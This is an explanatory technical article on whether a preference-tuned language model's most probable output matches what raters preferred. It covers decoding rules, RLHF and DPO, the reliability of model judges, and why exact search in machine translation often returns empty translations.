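# Does the most probable output of a preference-tuned model match what raters preferred?

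## Output probability, decoding and preference tuning

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate decoding rule picks one. The same model can give quite different responses under different rules. After learning to predict text, most assistants' models also go through preference tuning, which trains them further on people's judgments of which of two responses is better.

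The most probable response of a preference-tuned model may not be the one people like best, even if tuning makes well-liked responses more probable. In machine translation, for example, the most probable translation is often an empty string, though *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that random draws from the same system rarely return one. Checking for a similar mismatch in a preference-tuned model requires careful definitions of "probable" and "preferred".

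### The probability of a whole response

A model's probability for a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, including that of the special end marker that stops it. No token probability exceeds 1, so each further token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, which tends to make long responses less probable.

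Suppose the prompt asks for a pet that suits a small flat, and the model has only two possible first tokens, "A" with probability 0.6 and "Fish" with probability 0.4. After "A" come "cat" (0.4), "hamster" (0.35) or "budgie" (0.25), and the response ends. After "Fish" the response ends at once with probability 0.9, and otherwise continues with "perhaps". Multiplying along the branches gives five complete responses:

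| Response | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.32 |
| A hamster | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | 0.25 |
| A budgie | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Fish | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Fish perhaps | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | under 0.01 |

The mode is the single complete response with the highest probability, here "Fish". Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It starts with "A", because 0.6 is higher than 0.4, and ends at "A cat", whose probability is a third lower than the mode's. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calls greedy decoding myopic because the most probable next token may not be part of the most probable response.

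Checking every response to find the mode is feasible when there are only five, but not with a real model, because vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The usual approximation is beam search, which extends each partial response by one token at each step and keeps the k most probable results. Greedy decoding is beam search with k = 1 (*Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, 2019). With k = 2, the search keeps both "A" and "Fish" and finds the mode of the small tree. With a real model, a beam of five or ten covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses and may miss the mode.

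Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many draws, the tree's responses appear at the rates in the middle column, so 64% of samples are not the mode. Temperature adjusts the draw by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which experimenters often call "temperature 0". Lowering the temperature therefore moves a model's output towards the greedy response, which may not be the mode. In the right-hand column, at temperature 0.5, the greedy response "A cat" overtakes "Fish" because the sharpening acts on one step at a time.

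Chat systems usually also discard improbable tokens before each draw, most often by nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. The reason, according to Aboulalaâ, is that if implausible tokens together have a 3% chance of being drawn at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly include at least one, and the model then has to continue from that mistake.

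### A mode unlike any sample

The most probable outcome of a long sequence is often atypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is more likely on every toss. But according to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the most probable number of heads is 60, and the number lies between 50 and 70 with a probability of about 97%.

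Both statements are true. The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads, so getting 60 heads is far more probable than getting all heads.

Information theory has a name for the region where samples do land, the typical set. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines it, for N tosses and a small margin ε, as the sequences whose probability satisfies

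$$2^{-N(H+\varepsilon)} \le p(x_1,\dots,x_N) \le 2^{-N(H-\varepsilon)},$$

where H is the entropy, the average information in one toss. As N grows, nearly all of the probability falls inside this set, however small the margin. For the 60% coin H is about 0.97 bits per toss, while a run of heads carries only 0.74 bits per toss, well outside. The mode is too predictable to be typical.

*Making the Most of your Model* observes that coin tosses have no task and no notion of quality, so the coin example does not show that the all-heads sequence is a bad one. Text, however, can be good or bad. A good answer that can be phrased in a million ways divides its probability among those phrasings, while a curt stock reply with only one wording keeps all of its probability. The stock reply can therefore be the most probable output even when the model gives good answers nearly every time.

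How closely the coin resembles a model depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. If the leading token had a probability of 0.45 at every step, an illustrative figure that Aboulalaâ uses, sampling would pick the leading token ten times in a row about once in 2,900 attempts. But if a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, 100 tosses give all heads in about 90% of trials, so the most probable sequence is also the one usually seen. Preference tuning changes how concentrated a model's probabilities are, so results from untuned models do not necessarily apply to tuned ones.

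### Preference data, RLHF and DPO

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two candidate responses and a record of which one a rater chose. To turn choices into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden number r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

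$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where g is the gap between the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards mean an even split. A gap of 1 means that the better response wins about 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. The formula gives the chance of winning a comparison, which is a different quantity from the chance that a model writes the response.

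A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Its training adjusts it until the choices in the data are as probable as possible under the formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model, written π, to write responses with high reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model as it stood before preference tuning:

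$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the tuned model's samples. The number β sets how strongly the tuned model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

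The same work introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the RLHF objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It defines an implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

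The loss rewards making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. Suppose the reference model made the rejected response 100 times as probable as the preferred one, and tuning cuts that to 10 times. The implicit reward now favours the preferred response, but the tuned model is still ten times as likely to write the rejected one. Under both RLHF and DPO, the ideal tuned model's probabilities depend partly on the reference model's, so it keeps some of the reference model's tendencies.

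### Top choice, ranking and spread

"What raters preferred" can mean their top choice, their ranking of all the responses (including ones nobody would pick), or the spread of their choices, including their disagreements.

Suppose 100 people read three replies to a request for advice. Sixty like a brief reply best, thirty a detailed one and ten a joking one, and majorities rank the three in that order. A model that gives these replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 has the right mode but ranks the joking reply above the detailed one. A model that gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 has the right mode and ranking, but puts almost no probability on the replies that forty people like best. Even if the probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, someone still has to choose how to decode. Returning the mode always gives the most popular reply, so forty people never get their favourite. Sampling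 reproduces the spread of preferences but returns a less popular reply 40% of the time.

Whether a model should reproduce the spread of people's views depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should be aware of but which nobody wants it to assert in half of its answers. Reproducing the spread would therefore be a fault on a factual question, but a reader might well want it on a question of taste or politics.

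The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward gap to a 60% preference whether six raters in ten firmly prefer one response and four firmly prefer the other, or every rater wavers between the two. Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of one number per response can represent. There is then no ranking to recover, and "top choice" has no clear meaning.

The usual measures test different kinds of match between a model's outputs and raters' preferences. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. It scores the responses a system actually returns, so it tests something close to the top choice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least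 as high a probability as the rejected one. Even perfect ranking accuracy would not show that raters prefer the mode, the model's most probable response, because the mode may be a response that no rater ever saw. Measuring the spread of raters' preferences requires several judgments of the same pair, but Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the majority's verdict. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public exceptions, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

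### Human raters and their stand-ins

The most direct way to compare decoding rules is to show people the outputs. Chatbot Arena does this for whole systems by having a visitor type a request and vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Chen and colleagues call the human win rate the gold standard, but warn that it is expensive to measure and that the choice of raters can bias it. Most studies of decoding therefore replace human raters, usually with another language model.

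Decoding experiments often use two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. A judge either compares two systems' answers or grades each answer out of 10. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions without follow-ups. The tested model and a fixed baseline model respond to each instruction, and a judge returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline would score 50% against itself. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical decoding experiment, which changes only the decoding rule and uses GPT-4o to score the outputs on both benchmarks.

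Judges' preference for long answers matters especially here because decoding rules that search for high-probability outputs tend to produce short ones. The bias would count against such a rule regardless of the quality of its responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation of AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Some of the bias remains after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports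 that instructions about length alone moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

In an early study on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 81%. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with experts rose from about 70% when the two systems being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. A comparison of decoding rules usually compares a model's outputs with each other, so it falls at the less reliable end of that range.

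An automated judge can agree with people on single comparisons about as often as people agree with one another and still pick the wrong winner overall. Rafailov and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from an RLHF model. People preferred the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time. Under a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time, and so picked the wrong winner. Under a prompt that also asked about conciseness, it preferred them 54% of the time. Under both prompts, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

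Current judge models still often disagree with human raters. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Their median Cohen's kappa with the human votes was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the low agreement is an artefact, because the human votes excluded ties but the judges could return them, so every tie counted as a disagreement. A single visitor's vote is also a noisy standard. Ranking the nine systems averages out much of that noise, but the judges' correlations with the human ranking still ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The best two judges were cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which each picked the human winner in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference.

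Checking a model judge against other model judges also doesn't show whether it matches human raters. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged the same comparisons. Even when all twelve agreed, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than its three human annotators did on how comprehensive an analysis was, but the model judges' scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average.

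When people disagree, a judge can look better than any one of them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that, on arguments about banning single-use plastics, a judge matched the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed only 56% of the time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two judges of research ideas matched human annotators exactly in 64% and 65% of cases, while annotators matched each other in 44%. Most mismatches were between a tie and a preference, and few were opposite verdicts. These judges track a central tendency, which helps find a top choice but doesn't help measure the spread of opinion that a majority verdict discards.

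Reward models are a still cheaper substitute for human raters, but their quality varies widely. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the response that people had preferred in 72% to 88% of Arena pairs, depending on the subject. A public one did so in 57% to 71%, and guessing would give 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly for correctness, asking reward models to find the one right response among four. The best averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% when the right response had to follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. A reward model is also a poor judge of outputs that it helped to select, because its errors then count as successes.

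## Why the most probable translation is often a bad one

For years, researchers could look for a translation model's most probable output, its mode, only with beam search, which often misses it. When a translation was bad, they could not tell whether the model had given it the highest probability or the search had missed a more probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two causes with a search that always finds the mode.

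### Exact search and the empty translation

An exact search doesn't have to check every possible translation, because each added token lowers a translation's probability. Once the search has found a complete translation with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it can discard any partial translation that has fallen below that probability, along with every translation that begins with it.

Stahlberg and Byrne first run an ordinary beam search and use the probability of its result as the initial threshold. They then search depth-first, extending one partial translation as far as the threshold allows before backing up to try another. The search tries the end marker first at each step, so it soon has complete translations to compare. Each more probable one raises the threshold. When no partial translation above the threshold is left to extend, the most probable complete translation found is the mode.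 In the example of the pet for a small flat, greedy decoding would set the threshold at 0.24 with "A cat". The search would then find "Fish" and raise the threshold to 0.36, which no response beginning with "A" could exceed.

They ran this search with a Transformer, the standard neural architecture, translating 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

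| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better Transformer, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences, and with two systems that used other architectures, it was empty for 41.2% and 47.7%. Stahlberg and Byrne called it a highly unsatisfactory conclusion that the ordinary system worked only because its search failed to find the empty translations.

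### Why wider beams made translations worse

Translation researchers already knew a milder form of the problem as the "beam search curse". Widening the beam finds more probable translations, and at first better ones, but quality falls beyond a certain width. In an English-German experiment in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at a beam of 10 and then declined as the outputs became too short. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) reports a peak at 4 and a steep drop after it.

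Wider beams can produce worse translations because they keep very short candidates that narrower beams drop. An empty translation consists of the end marker alone, and a narrow beam usually drops it at the first step in favor of more probable first words. A wide beam may keep it, and its probability then stays the same while every unfinished candidate becomes less probable with each added word. Translations that stop after a few words have the same advantage. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne also ran slower searches, BLEU fell from 37.0 with a beam of 10 to 36.7 with a beam of 30 and 27.2 with exact search, while the average length fell from 100% of the human translation's to 98% and then 74%. Even a beam of 100 missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the full test set.

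A common fix is to divide a translation's log-probability by its length. This corrected the lengths, and exact search then scored 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search with a beam size of 10.

Wide beams bring out other faults besides brevity. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams in a multilingual system produced more output in the wrong language, which lowered BLEU. Much of that output was a near copy of the source sentence. A copy is about as long as a proper translation, so dividing the score by length does not remove it.

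Wider beams do less harm in translators built on large language models, at least at the beam widths people use. *Salute the Classic* (2024) reports that widening the beam raised the word overlap between one such model's output and the human translation, and hardly changed a measure of shared meaning. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling at temperature 0.7, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still treats beam search as the usual choice for translation. These results don't show that the models' most probable translations are good, because a beam of 5 gives little evidence about them.

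Cohere's chat model Command R showed a related fault when *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested it on prompts written in one language that ask for an answer in another. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the share of answers entirely in the requested language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with beam search with a beam size of 10.

### Good samples from a very flat distribution

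Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which in their view fails to account for whether a translation conveys the source. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz blamed the decision to search for the most probable translation (MAP decoding). They trained systems to translate between English and German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. They then compared human translations, random samples from the model and beam search outputs on length, single words, and ordered pairs of words, either adjacent or separated by other words. In most cases the samples came close to the human translations, while the beam outputs were usually too short and matched the training data least on nearly every measure. A model with a general bias towards short translations would also produce short samples, and these models mostly did not.

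Eikema and Aziz then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence to see how widely the models spread their probability. The ranges below cover the language pairs and directions.

| | Held-out sentences from the training data | English-German news | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability covered by the 1,000 samples, on average | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences where all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
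| Sentences where the beam output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

On news text, 1,000 samples from the model covered less than a tenth of the probability, and for more than half of the sentences they did not include the beam search output. The empty string was rarer still, appearing at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences and, where it appeared, an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz argued that with so little probability on any one translation, the most probable one is "essentially arbitrary". They argued that a decoding rule should use the whole distribution, and proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding to do this.

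Samples can resemble human translations as a group without being good individually. On English-German news, single samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9. The best of 30 samples, picked by comparison with the human translation, scored 35.7. So the model could produce translations as good as those from beam search, but a single random sample was usually worse.

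Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar tested the role of flatness by training the same architecture on grammar correction, which has fewer acceptable outputs than translation. They measured a sentence's ambiguity by the number of edits separating its human reference versions, relative to their length. Corrections differed much less than translations. The grammar model put an average of 40% of its probability on its most probable output, wider beams did not make its corrections worse, and any beam wider than 10 found the mode every time. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than a fifth of sentences. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce bad modes, which appear when a task has many acceptable outputs.

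A flat distribution explains only part of the problem. If a million good translations were nearly tied, the most probable output would be an arbitrary good translation. But the empty string is the most probable output half of the time, so something else must be making it more probable than the good translations.

### Rare noise with few variants

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that dirty training data is enough to do this, even if the model learns the data perfectly. Suppose that a source text has N valid outputs, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of training examples contains one of M bad outputs instead, also equally likely. A perfectly trained model gives each valid output the probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad output is the mode when

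$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

With 10 bad outputs and a short sentence that has 20 valid translations, the mode stays good as long as noise makes up less than 10/30, or a third, of the data. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which might have 2^100 valid versions, that threshold falls to 10/(2^100 + 10), or about 7.9 × 10^-30. If one training example in a trillion were noise, the model's mode would be noise, even though only one in a trillion of its samples would be. Yoshida and colleagues call such rare outputs with few variants low-entropy distractors.

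The second threshold assumes that all valid outputs are equally likely, which makes it look more exact than it is. Real models favour some wordings heavily, so the most probable bad output should be compared with the most probable good one. If a model put one millionth of its probability on a single good abstract, the ten bad outputs could together make up nearly one example in 100,000 before one of them became the most probable output. That is far more than 7.9 × 10^-30, though still less noise than many real datasets contain.

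*Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's doctoral thesis, gives an example from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings often used to train translators. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million German-English pairs have an empty English side. At that rate, the empty string is more probable than any proper translation once a sentence has more than about 256 equally good ones. Eight independent choices between two wordings are enough to produce about that many. Developers can filter out empty lines, but truncated ones are harder to catch. In one pair, the English for a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue:" is just "And". The thesis also cites an experiment by Ott and colleagues, who added untranslated copies of the source to the training data. When 1% of the examples were copies, the BLEU score fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20.

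Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search with MarianMT, a public Chinese-English system, and found that the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences. As in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, this happened more often for long sentences, even though the probability of the empty output fell slightly with length, from about 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. A long sentence has many more good translations, so each gets a smaller share of the probability, and the empty output is more likely to exceed every one of them. This is what the noise argument predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply handles long sentences badly.

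Noise can't explain every bad mode. The same team searched for the modes of a GPT-2 model trained to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story, and 28.7% of them were empty, although the stories are clean data. They attributed this to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's earlier training. Their derivation shows that a perfect model can have a bad mode, but it doesn't establish that noise is the cause in any particular imperfect model. In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) argued that none of the existing explanations is complete. He pointed to how hard it is to assign probabilities in contexts the model has never seen, and concluded that good modes are possible but not to be expected.

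### Modes of a fixed length

If the only problem is that noisy outputs are more probable than good ones, excluding the noisy ones should leave a good output as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable translation of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, MarianMT's most probable translation of any length was the empty string, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of 4 tokens was "Four people died", without a full stop. At 12 tokens it was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Its probability was about 1 in 15,000, lower than that of the empty string but higher than that of the most probable translations of 6, 8 or 10 tokens.

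The pattern held for sentences the team picked at random. Very short modes were often fragments, but longer ones were nearly always fluent and relevant. Of ten sentences with an empty overall mode, eight had a grammatical 12-token mode, and none of the ten 12-token modes was repetitive. For the story model, all 30 randomly selected fixed-length modes were grammatical and on topic.

These findings count against the argument from flatness. A 12-token mode also holds a tiny share of the probability, and it is usually a decent sentence, so a small share can't be what makes a mode bad. An earlier result from Stahlberg and Byrne is further evidence. When they restricted exact search to the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for a beam of 10, so among translations of the right length, the more probable ones were slightly better. Requiring a translation to be at least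 a quarter as long as the source did not help much, because the modes then clustered just above that minimum. The truncated lines in Europarl may explain this, since cut-off translations are noise too.

All of this evidence comes from short outputs. Exact search at a fixed length can rule out far fewer candidates, so it soon becomes too slow, and Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. At realistic lengths they used an approximate search, guided by a classifier that predicts how many tokens remain. With a beam of 5 and the length of the human translation, this search scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 59.9 for a beam search that was only forced to stop at the same length. It also found the more probable of the two translations more often. These results are encouraging, but an approximate search can't show what the true modes of long texts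 look like.

### Noise that spoils samples and spares the mode

Noise with many variants has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection writes stories with ten misspellings on average. The chance that a sample has none is 0.9^100, about 2.7 × 10^-5, or one story in 38,000. (The paper prints 10^-100, which is the chance that all 100 words are misspelled.)

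The mode, however, has no misspellings. Each word is nine times as likely to be spelled correctly as misspelled, so correcting a misspelling always makes the story more probable. The mode is like the all-heads sequence in the 60% coin example, except that here readers want it.

Sampling at a low temperature, or from only the most probable tokens, also reduces scattered errors like these without having to choose the single most probable output. If each word has only one possible misspelling, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a correct word from 90% to about 98.8%, and the chance of a story with no misspellings from one in 38,000 to about 29%.

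### Human ratings at high probability

The translation studies mostly judged quality by similarity to a human translation. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) instead used human ratings, and studied open-ended text. 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations of web passages on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The continuations were chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under a GPT-2 model, and all were exactly 30 tokens long, so short outputs had no advantage.

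Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, or a probability of roughly 0.14 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this fall the likelihood trap. In their examples, improbable continuations are gibberish and the most probable ones repeat the prompt. For a passage about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that mostly copied the passage's opening had a log-probability of −14. Each point on their curve averages only five sentences, so the turning point is approximate, but the fall in ratings fits with the copies that wide beam searches produce in translation.

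Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling almost never goes past it. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the rising part of the curve with a decoder that favoured probable continuations and rejected any past the turning point. It did worse than the usual token-by-token methods, which suggests that a whole text's probability is not a good guide to its quality even when texts past the turning point are excluded.

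### What this implies for preference tuning

If bad modes are model errors, preference tuning should correct only those that the preference data covers. Raters usually compare responses sampled from a model, so they will hardly ever see an empty response that is sampled once in 10,000 draws. Such data does not directly lower the empty response's probability, so this explanation gives little reason to expect much improvement.

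The argument from flatness gives more reason for optimism about tuned models. If tuning concentrates probability on fewer responses, the most probable response becomes more typical of what the model writes, as in grammar correction, and should be about as good as the model's samples.

The noise argument gives the clearest reason to expect an improvement, because tuning can act on both sides of the inequality. It can make bad outputs rarer, if raters see and reject them, and it can make the best good response more probable by reducing the number of its rivals. But on an open-ended request, tuning would have to change these probabilities a great deal. Yoshida's thesis gives the example of a request for a sonnet, with 2^100 acceptable poems and the bad response "I can't." It models tuning as restricting the untuned model to responses that get top marks. The refusal's probability is then at least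 the chance that the untuned model writes it times the chance that a rater gives it top marks by mistake. To bring that product below 2^-100, at least one of the two chances would have to be less than one in a quadrillion.

Actual chat models spread their probability over far fewer than 2^100 poems. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for that sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the poems began with "Upon". A model that repetitive may well have a sonnet as its mode. On the noise argument, then, tuning should help most where good answers are few or the model gives most of its probability to a few answers, and bad modes should persist longest on open-ended prompts. When Yoshida and colleagues searched LLaMA models tuned to follow instructions, the empty modes did come mostly from open-ended questions.

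## What the training objective makes most probable

Whether a preference-tuned model's most probable output is a good one depends on which distribution maximizes the training objective and on how close training gets to that distribution. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, and exactly one distribution achieves the maximum.

### The best possible tuned model

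For a prompt x, that distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. For any candidate model π, the objective is the average, over the model's own samples, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

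$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest only when π equals π*.

According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own. To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for r, which gave them the implicit reward. DPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

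Real training stops well short of π*, the theoretical optimum. Even the best model in Chen and colleagues' DPO experiments was far from it. Still, it helps to know which faults better training could remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the concentration of a tuned model's distribution with that of a target distribution, such as the spread of human responses. It divides the gap into a part due to imperfect training, which more data can shrink under suitable conditions, and a part due to the objective, which can remain with any amount of data. A bad mode in π* itself would be a fault of the objective.

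### The mode of the optimum

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. Taking logarithms, the mode of the ideal tuned model is

$$\arg\max_y \Big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

β works as an exchange rate between reward and reference probability. One extra point of reward, enough to win 73% of comparisons, makes up for a deficit of 1/β nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At β = 1 that is one nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. At β = 0.1 it is ten nats, a factor of about 22,000.

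The earlier example of a pet for a small flat shows the effect. Suppose that the five responses have the same probabilities as before under the reference model, and that raters prefer the hamster to the cat in 52.5% of comparisons. The last three columns give the ideal tuned model's probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 | under 0.01 |
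| A cat | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| A hamster | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| A budgie | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Fish perhaps | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

At β = 3 the mode is "Fish", as in the reference model. At β = 1 it is "A cat", which is neither the reference model's mode nor the raters' favourite. The hamster becomes the mode only when β falls below about 0.75.

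In general, the response with the highest reward, y⁺, is the mode only if its lead over every rival y is large enough to cover any disadvantage under the reference model:

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y) \;\ge\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}.$$

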